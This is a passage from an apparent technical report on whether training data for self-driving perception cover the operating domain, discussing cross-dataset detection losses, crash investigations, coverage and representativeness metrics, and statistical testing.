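| Trained on → tested on | Score in 3D | Score from above |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI → Waymo | 11.9 (85.3) | 45.2 (90.1) |
| Waymo → KITTI | 13.1 (82.5) | 51.9 (88.0) |
| KITTI → Lyft | 51.8 (87.3) | 81.7 (90.2) |
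| Lyft → Waymo | 64.7 (85.3) | 87.0 (90.1) |
| nuScenes → Lyft | 38.2 (87.3) | 89.0 (90.2) |

The detector trained on German data loses 73 points in 3D detection on Waymo's data. Its 35-point loss on Lyft's data is a bigger problem for a safety argument, because the German and Lyft datasets both show dry roads in daylight and would match perfectly on a checklist of weather and light.

Yet the detectors still found most of the cars. When Wang and colleagues lowered the required overlap between predicted and true boxes below 40% in tests on KITTI, the detectors trained on other datasets did about as well as the one trained on KITTI. Their boxes were in roughly the right places but were the wrong size. Lidar measures a car from one side, so the detector has to infer the hidden dimensions from the cars in its training data, and it tended to predict the sizes common there. The best-selling vehicle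 in the US was a pickup about five metres long, while Germany's was the four-metre Volkswagen Golf.

To find out how much of the loss came from size, they gave each roughly located car its true dimensions and left its position and rotation unchanged. The German detector's score on Waymo's data rose from 11.9 to 77.1. Nobody has the true dimensions of every passing car in operation, so they also tried corrections that a developer could actually make:

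- Adding the average size difference between the two datasets to every predicted box raised the 3D score only to 16.2. In the opposite direction, from Waymo to KITTI, it lowered the score from 13.1 to 3.9. The detectors had already adjusted their boxes slightly to the local cars, so the addition overcorrected.
- Resizing the cars in the German training scenes to the American average, points included, and then continuing the training raised the score to 53.3. This needs only average dimensions, which could come from vehicle registration offices or sales data.
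- Continuing the training with ten labelled scenes from the target dataset raised it to 70.9.

The resizing recovered 56% of the gap without any labelled images from the US, and ten scenes recovered 80%. These results are encouraging for developers who already know about the problem. But an ODD is unlikely to list car size, so the developers would have had to suspect that it mattered, or test on American data, before they could correct for it.

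A difference between training and operation doesn't always reduce performance, because the new sensor may be better. The detector trained on nuScenes has a bird's-eye-view score of 73.4 on its own dataset but 89.0 on Lyft's, probably because Lyft's scanners return more points per car. Wang and colleagues conclude that sensor quality matters more in testing than in training.

Each swap changed both the cities and the scanner, and many also changed the country or the weather. Apart from car size, the experiment therefore can't show how much each change contributed to the loss. The published results also cover only cars. Pedestrians vary less in length than cars do, but they return far fewer laser points, and the car results don't show which difference would matter more.

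Later work recovered much more of the loss. In *ST3D*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2021) had a detector trained on Waymo's data label KITTI scenes, then trained it further on the labels it was most confident about. They also randomly rescaled the cars during the initial training so that the detector relied less on one typical size. Using a detector other than PointRCNN, they raised the 3D score on KITTI from 27.5 to 61.8 without any human labels from Germany. Adding the average size of German cars raised it to 73.4, compared with 73.5 for a detector trained on KITTI.

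The shuttle could then move from Seville to Bergen without a whole new labelled dataset for training, but it would still need recordings from Bergen and a labelled test set to show that the adaptation worked. Self-training can also reinforce mistakes, because a detector that confidently overlooks a kind of object produces no labels of that object to learn from.

### When the old score predicts the new one

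Although losses on particular pairs of datasets can be large, experiments in image classification suggest that test scores still carry some information about new conditions. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. The accuracy of existing models fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but models that had done better on the old test set also did better on the new one.

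Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found the same regularity for several other changes, including satellite images from different years and regions and wildlife photographs from different camera traps. When each model's accuracy on new data is plotted against its accuracy on familiar data, the points lie close to a line. This held across architectures, amounts of training data and training times. The pattern is much tighter than one would expect from the bounds on transfer described earlier, which also allow for models that do well on familiar data and terribly on new data.

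This is good evidence for choosing between models. If a team has two candidate detectors and no data from the new city, the one that scored higher on the old data is usually the better bet. It is weaker evidence for a safety argument, which needs the actual error rate. Accuracy is usually well below its old level on new data, and the team can find out how far below only by testing some models on labelled data from the new city, which it could also use to test its own detector directly.

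The regularity also has exceptions. Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations for some kinds of artificial corruption and for tissue images from different hospitals. The earlier comparison of prediction intervals in engineering found almost no correlation under severe shift, though it measured the quality of the intervals rather than accuracy.

For safety, the most serious qualification is that averages can hide failures. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched the new data in standard benchmarks for subsets where the pattern breaks down. They found coherent subsets, sometimes more than half of the new data, in which models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse. One possible reason is that a model improves its average by relying on a cue that is usually right, such as a pavement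 under a pedestrian, and then fails more often where the cue is absent. Because the search selects unfavourable examples, it can't show how common such cases are in operation. But it does show that a strong correlation between accuracy on familiar and new data across a whole test set doesn't guarantee the same correlation for a subset, such as people on a carriageway at night.

### Models trained on the web

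Since about 2021, developers have increasingly started from large pretrained models instead of training a network only on their own recordings. An early example is CLIP, the image-and-text model that helped label pedestrians in the search for weak slices. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) compares CLIP, trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the internet, with a conventional network trained on ImageNet. Both models scored 76.2% on ImageNet. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects from odd angles and in unusual places, the conventional network fell to 32.6%, while CLIP reached 72.3%. On sketches, the conventional network scored 25.2% and CLIP scored 60.2%.

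These are large gains, and CLIP clearly lies above the line on which ordinary models fall. But CLIP had probably seen many sketches and odd angles on the web, so it may not be better at handling new kinds of image; fewer kinds may simply be new to it. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2025) tested this by filtering a web-scale collection into natural photographs and artistic renditions, and training CLIP models on the filtered sets. They found that a significant part of the original performance came from training examples in the same style as the test images. Much of CLIP's apparent transfer therefore came from training data broad enough to already cover the "new" images.

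This can help a developer, since broad coverage is useful whatever it is called. Street scenes give a similar result. In *Stronger, Fewer, & Superior*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2024) adapted large pretrained vision models to label every pixel of a street image with a category such as road, person or car. They left the pretrained parameters unchanged and trained a small number of additional ones on computer-generated street images. On Cityscapes, the adapted system reached a mean overlap of 78.4% between the predicted and correct regions. Ferreira and colleagues give 84.5% for the best model on the Cityscapes leaderboard at the time of their survey. The gap of about six points is small for a system whose street training used no real photographs.

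However, real streets were absent only from the last stage of training in that work. One of the main pretrained models was DINOv2, which Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained on 142 million images. Those included more than a million street-level photographs from the Mapillary collection, as well as web images that they selected for their similarity to Cityscapes and KITTI.

Developers who compare the ODD with the training data in a safety argument now have to specify which training data they mean. For the shuttle's original detector, they could examine a recording campaign with known routes, hours and cameras. For a pretrained network, they might have a well-documented set of 50,000 street images in addition to hundreds of millions of images without labels for weather, location or camera. They can't count the pedestrians on wet nights in the larger set, and often they don't have access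 to it.

Production systems are moving in the same direction. According to the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), Tesla trained the network that processes camera images in its latest driving software on "millions of internet videos". Tesla claims a 25-fold improvement in the rate of critical interventions, but this figure combines all such interventions, so we can't tell from it whether driving in dense fog improved as much as driving in ordinary traffic.

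The shuttle's figures show how an average can hide the difference. Suppose a pretrained network halves the miss rate on dry days, dry nights and wet days but leaves it at 6% on wet nights. The overall miss rate falls by 37% on the test data, from 0.235% to about 0.15%, but by 25% with the mix of conditions in operation, from 0.61% to about 0.46%.

There is some reason to expect this distribution of gains. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) compared how often a concept appears in five pretraining datasets with how well 34 models handled it. Performance rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of frequency, so each equal gain required multiplying the number of examples by the same factor. If ten times as many examples add ten points, a concept needs a thousand times as many to gain thirty. Common objects appear that often on the web, but a child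 in a dark poncho beside a parked van probably doesn't. The study measured classification, retrieval and image generation, so it is unclear how far the relationship holds for a detector trained further on driving data.

### What investigators found after real failures

Benchmarks measure losses in scores, not harm. Findings from official investigations of crashes and traffic violations give much less support to a simple explanation based on training data than the experiments might suggest.

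Ryan and McDermid use the 2018 Tempe collision, in which an Uber test car killed a woman crossing the road with her bicycle, to show what can happen when a network lacks understanding. A 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, gives a more complicated account. The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the class changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was moving steadily into the car's path.

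Uber's developers had not designed the system to expect pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. They had also programmed it to wait one second before reacting to an emergency, to avoid braking for false alarms. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the safety operator looking at her phone instead of the road, and that contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators. It did not attribute the misclassification to the training data. More training images of people pushing bicycles might have helped, but software that kept a record of an object's earlier positions might have helped too.

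A current investigation by NHTSA, the US road safety agency, relates more closely to weather and light. In October 2024 the agency opened *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), an evaluation of about 2.4 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that requires constant supervision. By the time NHTSA upgraded the evaluation to an engineering analysis in March 2026, it had identified nine crashes, one fatal. According to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, the engineering analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles, and such an analysis is often the last step before a recall.

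The conditions include sun glare, fog and dust, which NHTSA describes as common on roads. In the crashes it reviewed, the system either failed to detect that camera visibility was degraded or warned the driver only just before impact. In some crashes, it also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla updated the function that detects degraded visibility, but Jalopnik reports that the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes.

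NHTSA (2026) asks whether this function warns the driver in time. Its findings concern a missing warning when the image is poor, and they don't establish whether Tesla's training data contained too little glare or whether no amount of data would let a camera see through it. The investigation was still under way in July, when NHTSA requested more data from Tesla (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). In October, *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (Digital Trends, 2026) still described it as an engineering analysis.

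Driverless cars operated by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, passed stopped school buses with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm in the autumn of 2025. By Waymo's account, the cars recognised the buses but made the wrong decision, so the

 failure was not a case of rare objects missing from the data. Waymo recalled the software in December. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account, describes cars that had already stopped, or were stopping, for the bus. A software release that August had changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the system sometimes concluded that it was blocking the bus, applied a rule against obstructing priority vehicles, and drove on. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions, and said it had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November.

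NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes another violation, in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, in clear weather and daylight on a dry road. An empty Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. The query suggests that the software had low confidence in what it detected, but the findings are preliminary and the NTSB has not determined a probable cause.

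In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether the remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said it had finished the update. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* adds that the agency wants to identify what caused the incidents.

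Perception may also have contributed to another Waymo recall, which covers 3,871 vehicles that could drive at speed into closed freeway lanes. According to the notice quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* (2026), the cars may have either given too much priority to avoiding other hazards or failed to recognise the construction zone. The report filed with NHTSA (2026) lists affected software from March 2022 to May 2026, so the defect may have existed for years before a series of events in April 2026 exposed it. The notice does not connect the failure to training data.

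### Known differences and unknown ones

In every experiment described here, the researchers chose how the training and test data would differ before measuring the effect. Wang and colleagues could swap Germany for the US because datasets existed for both countries, and researchers who add fog to images already know that fog matters. The overall effect of a condition missing from training also depends on how often it occurs in operation, as in the shuttle's snow example. A benchmark estimates the detector's error rate in that condition but not how often the condition occurs, and it can't include conditions that nobody has thought of.

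Incident reports reveal some unforeseen conditions, but only after someone has noticed and reported a failure. They rarely include how often vehicles met the same condition without trouble, so they don't give a frequency. The count of failures may also be too low. NHTSA believes that limitations in Tesla's internal data and labelling could have led the company to under-report crashes in poor visibility.

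## How can one test whether the data cover the declared domain?

Developers can look for a mismatch before launch by comparing their datasets with the written ODD, with statistics about the place of operation, or with unlabelled images from a shuttle that a human drives along the route. These comparisons take fairly little effort because they don't require running the detector, but for the same reason they can't show whether it works.

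Comparing the data with the ODD requires metadata, a record of the conditions in each image. The shuttle's developers could take the time of day from the camera's clock and the rainfall from a weather service. People or another model would have to label the glare and the crowds on the pavement. If somebody labels a foggy image as snow, the data appear to cover snow when they don't.

### Single conditions, pairs and triples

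The simplest test for completeness is whether every listed value occurs somewhere in the data. Suppose the shuttle's developers describe each image by ten attributes, such as light, rain and glare, with four possible values each. For a stricter test, they can require every combination of values from two attributes, three attributes or all ten.

| Coverage | Combinations required | Combinations in one image |
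|---|---|---|
| Single values | 40 | 10 |
| Pairs | 720 | 45 |
| Triples | 7,680 | 120 |
| All ten attributes | 1,048,576 | 1 |

About 30 well-chosen images can cover all 720 pairs. They contain at most 3,600 triples, so more than half of the triples remain untested, as do nearly all of the million full combinations. A pairwise test can miss, for example, the triple from the stop-sign example: fog, an obscured sign and low light.

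SoS-VO's *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, from a US research network for computer security, describes two conventional alternatives, choosing data at random and collecting very large volumes of it. These methods cover pairs of attribute values better than larger combinations. If the rarest value of each attribute occurs in 5% of images, independently of the others, two such values occur together in 1 in 400 images and three in 1 in 8,000. For a 95% chance of at least one example, developers need about 1,200 independent images for a particular pair and about 24,000 for a particular triple.

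*Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) uses k-projection coverage, the share of all possible combinations of k attributes that appear in a dataset. Developers can also use this measure to find which new image would fill the most gaps. One suggestion in the paper is a scene that is "sunny with snow and a rainbow", so developers have to filter the suggestions by how likely each scene is and how hard it would be to record.

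Sahu and Carlan's process combines this measure with others. They applied it to a stop-sign recogniser and to a network that marks railway tracks. Both performed worse on the enlarged test sets. Sahu and Carlan regard this as a success because the new images revealed weaknesses. Like the final test set in the stop-sign example, the enlarged sets are useful for finding failures but not for estimating performance in operation.

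### A collision-avoidance system with 76,416 cells

Many full combinations are impossible or harmless, and removing them can make complete coverage more realistic. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, remove such combinations for VerticalCAS, an experimental system that uses neural networks to advise a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Its inputs are the difference in altitude, each aircraft's vertical speed, the time until the two aircraft are closest, and the system's previous advice.

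In this method, the engineers first merge similar parameters where possible, which wasn't necessary for VerticalCAS. They then work out how the parameters depend on each other, write constraints that exclude some combinations, and divide each parameter into ranges called bins. A cell is one combination of bins. With 100, 32, 32, 60 and 9 bins for the five inputs, VerticalCAS has 55,296,000 cells.

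Stefani and colleagues leave out the previous advice because it doesn't describe the positions of the aircraft. They also leave out the other aircraft's vertical speed, because that aircraft always flies level in their simulations. This reduces the number of cells to 192,000.

Their first constraint comes from physics. The pilot's aircraft can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet per minute. With τ seconds left, it can come within 100 feet of the other aircraft's altitude only if the present difference is at most

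h_max(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 3,200 · τ/60) feet.

The declared domain is limited to altitude differences of up to 1,500 feet. With 10 seconds left, h_max is about 633 feet, so the engineers can ignore larger differences. A second constraint removes encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically. Together the constraints leave 76,416 cells.

A cell counts as covered if at least one data point falls inside it. Existing simulations had produced 1.97 million rows of data, which covered 6,455 of the 192,000 cells, or 3.36%, before the constraints were applied. Afterward, the data covered only 2,001, or 2.62%, of the remaining cells. The engineers therefore considered more than two-thirds of the originally covered cells irrelevant. Nobody had designed the simulations for coverage. The method lists the missing cells, which the engineers can use to create new simulations.

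Stefani and colleagues say that their constraints discard no safety-relevant combination, but this depends on the other aircraft flying level. The declared domain allows both aircraft to climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet per minute. If they moved towards each other vertically at that speed, an altitude difference of about 1,167 feet could matter with 10 seconds left. The second constraint is also less cautious than the altitude limit, which allows for the pilot's aircraft changing to its maximum vertical speed. The second constraint relies on that aircraft's present direction. With 40 seconds left, an aircraft slightly below the other and descending slowly could still climb into its path.

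Even 100% coverage would show only that the engineers had tried every cell, not that the system gave the right advice in each. VerticalCAS's cells divide up the networks' own inputs, so every input in a covered cell is numerically close to one the engineers tried. Coverage would show less for a camera, because one image from a cell such as "wet night, strong glare, crowded pavement" is much weaker evidence about the rest of the cell.

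### Tracing images to the domain and back

When a check finds a gap, developers have to know which images support which part of the ODD before they can decide what to record or remove. Rabe's 2026 plan for a doctoral thesis, *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, proposes a formal link between the dataset and the ODD. The ODD becomes a set of scenarios, each with a description of the vehicle, the other moving objects and the environment. Developers specify where each moving object can be, how fast it can go and what paths it can follow. The environment might be a city street with at least 500 lux of light. Logical constraints exclude scenarios that make no sense, such as a car crossing a motorway.

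A support function then maps each scenario to the data points that show it. If the shuttle's developers look up "cyclist crosses from the left at dusk" and find no images, they know what to record. They can also start from an image and look for a matching scenario. If there is none, the image lies outside the ODD, like the images that the runway researchers removed from LARD.

Rabe defines three properties to check with this mapping. Completeness is whether the data cover the scenarios, and sufficient support requires a minimum number of data points for a scenario. Support distribution is meant to show that the dataset represents the ODD without bias. Checking it takes more than the mapping, because an ODD doesn't usually specify how often each scenario occurs. A dataset with equal numbers of images for every scenario might look unbiased even if some scenarios are much more common on the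 road than others.

The workflow starts with a plain-language ODD, followed by a list of its dimensions, a formal specification, an analysis of the existing data, and the removal or addition of data points. Rabe expects this to shrink datasets substantially while preserving performance, but the experiments to test this on KITTI, Cityscapes and nuScenes are still planned. Removing images from outside the ODD could hurt performance, since such images can help in training, as EASA's guidance recognises.

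Tracing can reveal images that match no listed scenario and listed scenarios that have no images. It cannot reveal a scenario that is missing from both the list and the images, as electric scooters were in the earlier example.

### Comparing frequencies

A dataset can be complete even if it has one image of rain and a million of sunshine. Representativeness is a separate property, and developers need a target distribution to test it. *MLEAP final deliverable* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, 2024), the report of an EASA research project on approving machine learning, describes training data as samples of the operational context. A test of representativeness checks whether a particular dataset fits that description.

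*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), a companion to the paper on cells, ranks the sources for choosing the target. Developers use real operational data if they have it. Otherwise they use, in order of preference, data from representative simulations, a physics-based assumption, or expert knowledge or existing standards. If none of these is available, they mark the parameter as undefined.

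EASA suggests the chi-squared test as one option. The test compares the number of data points in each bin with the number expected under the target, and calculates how likely differences at least this large would be if the data came from the target. The result depends heavily on the amount of data. Suppose wet days make up 15% of the shuttle's operation. A dataset of 100 images with 20% wet days would pass at the usual 5% significance level, while a dataset of a million images with 15.2% would fail. The larger dataset matches operation much more closely, but it has enough images for the test to detect a trivial difference.

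Stefani and colleagues found the same problem when they tested the time until closest approach, which was almost uniformly distributed by design. The chi-squared test rejected uniformity for every number of bins they tried. They attribute this to the size of the dataset. Successive rows from one simulated flight also aren't independent, which probably made the problem worse.

They therefore use two measures of the size of a difference. With P for the target distribution and Q for the data, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is

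D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log(P(x)/Q(x)).

Stefani and colleagues define Cramér's V as √(χ²/n), where χ² is the chi-squared statistic and n is the number of data points. V and the divergence are both 0 when the distributions match. They rate a divergence below 0.05 as excellent and one of 0.5 or more as a failure. For V, the limits are 0.1 and 0.4. These are their own guide values, since EASA sets no thresholds.

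The table gives some of their results for VerticalCAS and for HCAS, a similar system that gives horizontal advice.

| Parameter | Bins with data | KL divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude difference (VerticalCAS) | 89.65% | 1.04 (fail) | 0.17 (good) |
| Own vertical speed (VerticalCAS) | 64.35% | 1.55 (fail) | 0.24 (moderate) |
| Time to closest approach (VerticalCAS) | 100% | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.001 (excellent) |
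| Relative heading (HCAS) | 95.29% | 1.16 (fail) | 0.56 (fail) |

The altitude data fill nearly 90% of the bins but fail the divergence test. Most of the recorded differences are below 500 feet, while the target distribution spreads across the whole range up to 2,800 feet. Coverage is therefore fairly good, but representativeness is poor. The mismatch may come from the target as well as the data, because experts assumed a normal distribution, while the simulations deliberately produced near-collisions, in which the aircraft are at similar altitudes.

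The "good" rating for altitude is probably a mistake. By the formula, V is at least twice the total variation distance, so a V of 0.17 would mean a distance of at most 0.085, which is inconsistent with the large difference just described. The published V values seem to be about ten times too small. When two distributions nearly match, V² should be about twice the KL divergence. For the time parameter in HCAS, the reported divergence of 0.0019 implies a V of about 0.06, but the paper gives 0.006. Dividing χ² by an extra factor of 99, the number of bins minus one, would explain the tenfold gap. Without that division, V for altitude would be about 1.7, and altitude would fail on both measures.

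A dataset can also meet guide values of this kind despite a serious gap. Suppose snow makes up 1% of the shuttle's operation but only one image in 100,000, while all other conditions are in the right proportions. The divergence is then about 0.06 and V about 0.10, both of which count as "good". Stefani and colleagues also require at least one data point in every bin, which rules out a dataset without any snow but can be satisfied by a single snowy image.

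Comparing each parameter with its target separately can miss errors in how conditions combine. Suppose it rains in 20% of the images and is dark in 25%, exactly as in operation. The share of images that are both rainy and dark can still be anything from 0 to 20%. Specifying the probability of every combination isn't practical, because ten attributes with four values each would need more than a million probabilities.

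Wiesbrock proposes a compromise called a probabilistically extended ontology (PEON), a structured description of the domain with probabilities attached. Developers specify how often each value occurs on its own, which takes only 30 independent numbers for the ten attributes. They describe the important dependencies as functions, for instance that summer is usually warmer than winter. An algorithm fills in the remaining probabilities. Developers can use the completed model to draw representative test cases, reweight old test results and check the balance of the training data. Wiesbrock demonstrates the modelling on automatic train operation.

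The completed model's accuracy depends on which dependencies the developers thought of, because the frequencies of individual conditions don't determine how often they occur together. The developers also have to decide how finely to divide the domain. Wiesbrock uses a "uniformity hypothesis" to decide when to stop dividing. In software testing, such a hypothesis treats all inputs within one part of the domain as equivalent. This assumption can fail for a camera, as in the earlier example of the smeared windscreen on wet nights.

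### OASISS

OASISS (ODD-based AI Safety In autonomouS Systems), the method behind the London snow example, assesses completeness and representativeness together. Researchers at WMG, a University of Warwick department, developed it with the self-driving company Wayve and presented it to the UN working party on automated vehicles in 2025. The meeting's documents include WMG's *Guidance proposal for AI Dataset Assessment for Automated Driving Systems* (2025).

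The first step is to check whether the datasets contain both the conditions in the ODD and those the vehicle is likely to encounter outside it. MATT3R's *OASISS micro parameters and the real work of safer autonomy*, an account by a company that sells driving data, adds that the method scores each scenario, value and "micro-parameter" yes or no. Micro-parameters are details that affect perception but that an ODD usually omits, such as the reflectivity of clothing, worn lane markings or glare on the windscreen. Including them in the specification addresses a weakness of ODD checklists, although someone still has to think of each one.

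The second step compares how often conditions occur in the data with how often they occur at the place of deployment. In a rainy area, for example, the data should reflect Warwick's "rainfall distribution over time". According to MATT3R, developers divide continuous quantities such as rainfall into standard bins and calculate how far the data diverge from the target operational domain. They can take the target frequencies from weather records, maps, incident reports and road trials. The method also includes joint distributions, and expert drivers help choose which combinations of conditions matter. This keeps the number of combinations manageable, though drivers may overlook conditions such as sensor noise.

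In the third step, the acceptability argument, developers may justify not meeting some of the requirements. Suppose heavy rain makes up 10% of the shuttle's operation but 1% of its test data. The developers could argue that this is acceptable because a separate test with 2,000 pedestrians in heavy rain met its own target. They could instead argue that the detector is robust to rain in general, but that argument would be much weaker. An assessor therefore has to judge the evidence for each exception as well as the scores.

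Warwick claims in its announcement that OASISS will determine whether a self-driving system is safe enough to operate. An assessment of datasets can't establish that on its own, because a good network and a bad one trained on the same data would receive the same scores.

### Separate datasets for separate purposes

A test dataset can't both match operational frequencies and be full of rare dangerous cases. Wiesbrock wants the test set to include critical and normal situations in proportion to how often they occur. Sahu and Carlan define a good test dataset as one that exercises the system with problematic inputs. Both are sensible, but the first is for estimating average performance and the second is for finding failures.

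The shuttle's detector should be tested on both a representative set and a targeted one. Suppose wheelchair users make up 0.1% of pedestrians on the route. To show with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than 3% of them, the developers need at least 99 independent examples, even if it finds every one. A representative test set would have to include about 99,000 pedestrians to contain that many. A targeted set needs only the 99 wheelchair users, but it can't be used to estimate the overall miss rate.

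The developers can therefore keep one representative test set to estimate average performance and targeted test sets for dangerous conditions, and train on whatever mix produces the best detector. Each dataset then needs its own requirement. A targeted set would fail a test of representativeness, but that is not a defect. If the developers know how often each condition occurs in operation, they can also estimate the average from a set with extra rare cases by weighting the results, as in the earlier calculation with 2,500 pedestrians from each condition.

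Current practice makes this separation more important. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes a "data flywheel", in which developers look for images that the network got wrong in production, have people relabel them and retrain the network. Each round adds more of these difficult cases, which deliberately moves the training distribution away from the distribution in operation. If the developers added the same cases to the representative test set, its score would no longer estimate average performance on the street.

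Abbaspour and colleagues also describe data collection as a series of decisions about where to drive next, aiming to cover as many of the required combinations as possible in as few kilometres as possible. This is an efficient way to achieve completeness, but a crew following such a plan would seek out rain after recording enough sunshine, so the developers would need a different sampling plan for the representative set.

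### Comparing the images themselves

Every test described so far depends on a list of attributes. Developers can do without the list by comparing stored images directly with images from the shuttle's route, without labelling either set. *Unsupervised estimation of domain applicability of models* notes that labelling new data is often costly or not feasible.

A two-sample test checks whether two collections could have come from the same distribution. The developers choose a statistic, such as the difference in average brightness between the training images and the operational ones, and calculate it. They then pool the images, divide them at random into two groups of the original sizes and recalculate the statistic. Repeating this several thousand times shows how large a difference chance alone produces. If only 1% of the random divisions give a difference at least as large as the real one,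 chance is an unlikely explanation.

The choice of statistic limits what such a test can detect. Average brightness won't reveal that the pedestrians wear different clothes. One broader statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy, uses a measure k of how similar two images are:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 · E[k(x, y)].

Here x and x′ are independent training images, y and y′ are independent operational images, and E is the average. The result is positive if images are more similar within each collection than across the two. With a suitable k, it is zero only when the distributions are identical, but with a limited sample the test may miss differences that have little effect on k.

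Another approach is to train a classifier to tell training images from operational images. The developers label each image only by its origin, train the classifier on some of the images and test it on the rest. They measure balanced accuracy, the average of the classifier's success rates on the two kinds of image, so that guessing scores 50% even if there are more images of one kind.

This score has a direct connection to the total variation distance (TV). Suppose the classifier assigns a set A of images to operation. If P(A) and Q(A) are the probabilities of that set under the training and operational distributions, its balanced accuracy is

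½ · [1 − P(A) + Q(A)] = ½ · [1 + Q(A) − P(A)].

For any set A, Q(A) − P(A) is at most the total variation distance (TV), so the best possible balanced accuracy is (1 + TV)/2. For the shuttle's four conditions, TV was 0.25, so a classifier given only the condition could reach a balanced accuracy of at most 62.5%, by assigning dry days to the training data and everything else to operation.

Conversely, a balanced accuracy of a implies a distance of at least 2a − 1, so a score of 90% implies at least 0.8, before sampling error. With 1,000 fresh, independent images from each collection, the 95% lower limit for the accuracy is about 88.9%, which lowers the minimum distance to about 0.78. Leakage would inflate this score too, so the developers should keep all the images from one drive on the same side of the split.

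A high score doesn't mean the detector will perform worse, because the classifier may be using the green tint of a new camera, which the detector might ignore. *Certification in Operational Environments* (Cody, 2020) proposes an "operating envelope" that includes every environment within a certain distance of the original one. The idea rests on a bound of the kind derived by Ben-David and colleagues, so it has the same limits. An environment outside the envelope may be harmless. The bound gives little assurance about an environment inside it unless the bound's constant term is small, and unlabelled images can't establish that.

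Developers can compare the detector's internal features instead of the images to ignore irrelevant differences such as the tint. But this comparison can also miss differences that matter, because processing can remove differences between two distributions but never add any. If the detector doesn't respond to a person in a snowstorm, its features may look like those of an empty street, and the comparison would then find no difference because the detector has failed.

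A low score is even harder to interpret. The two distributions may be close, the classifier may be too weak, or the developers may have too few images. If the only difference is that 1% of operational images show snow, even a perfect classifier can reach only 50.5%, which is easy to mistake for chance. If the developers recorded the operational images in summer, those images will not show snow at all. In a sample of 1,000 independent images, a condition that occurs once in 10,000 is absent about 90% of the time.

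Showing that the two distributions are close requires an upper limit on the distance between them, and a classifier provides only a lower limit. For a short list of conditions, developers can estimate an upper limit by counting how often each condition occurs, but this takes a lot of data. The shuttle's bound for a miss rate of 1% required a distance below 0.00765, while two samples of 10,000 images from the same distribution over the four conditions would differ by about 0.008 on average through chance alone. There are far too many possible images to count in this way, so any upper limit for whole images depends on further assumptions about how images vary.

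Comparing unlabeled images also can't reveal changes in the correct answers, as when half of the dark smudges on the shuttle's route turn out to be people. The most practical use of the classifier is therefore to select images for the developers to inspect, namely the operational images that it identifies with the most confidence. If these show a tint, the developers can test the detector on tinted copies of labeled images. If they show an unfamiliar kind of vehicle or clothing, people will have to label some of them before anyone can measure how the detector performs.

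## How much operational testing shows that performance carries over?

The shuttle's developers can test the detector on the street instead of comparing datasets. They drive the shuttle along its route with a safety operator on board, have people label the pedestrians in a random sample of the recordings, and count how many the detector missed. Because the test sample comes from operation, they can skip premise 3, that the data cover the ODD.

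The test relies on four other assumptions:

- Conditions occur about as often during the test as in later service.
- The samples are independent.
- The labels are correct.
- The detector stays the same.

According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), testing supports a reliability claim only if all of it used the same version of the software. If the developers retrain the detector after a failure, their earlier testing no longer counts.

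### Three divided by n

Reliability engineers count demands, which are occasions when a system has to respond correctly. For the shuttle, a demand could be one encounter with a pedestrian, and a failure could be detecting the person too late to brake or not at all. If the detector fails in each encounter with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of n encounters without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, the limit is about 3/n. To show with 95% confidence that the detector fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters, the developers need about 30,000 encounters without a failure.

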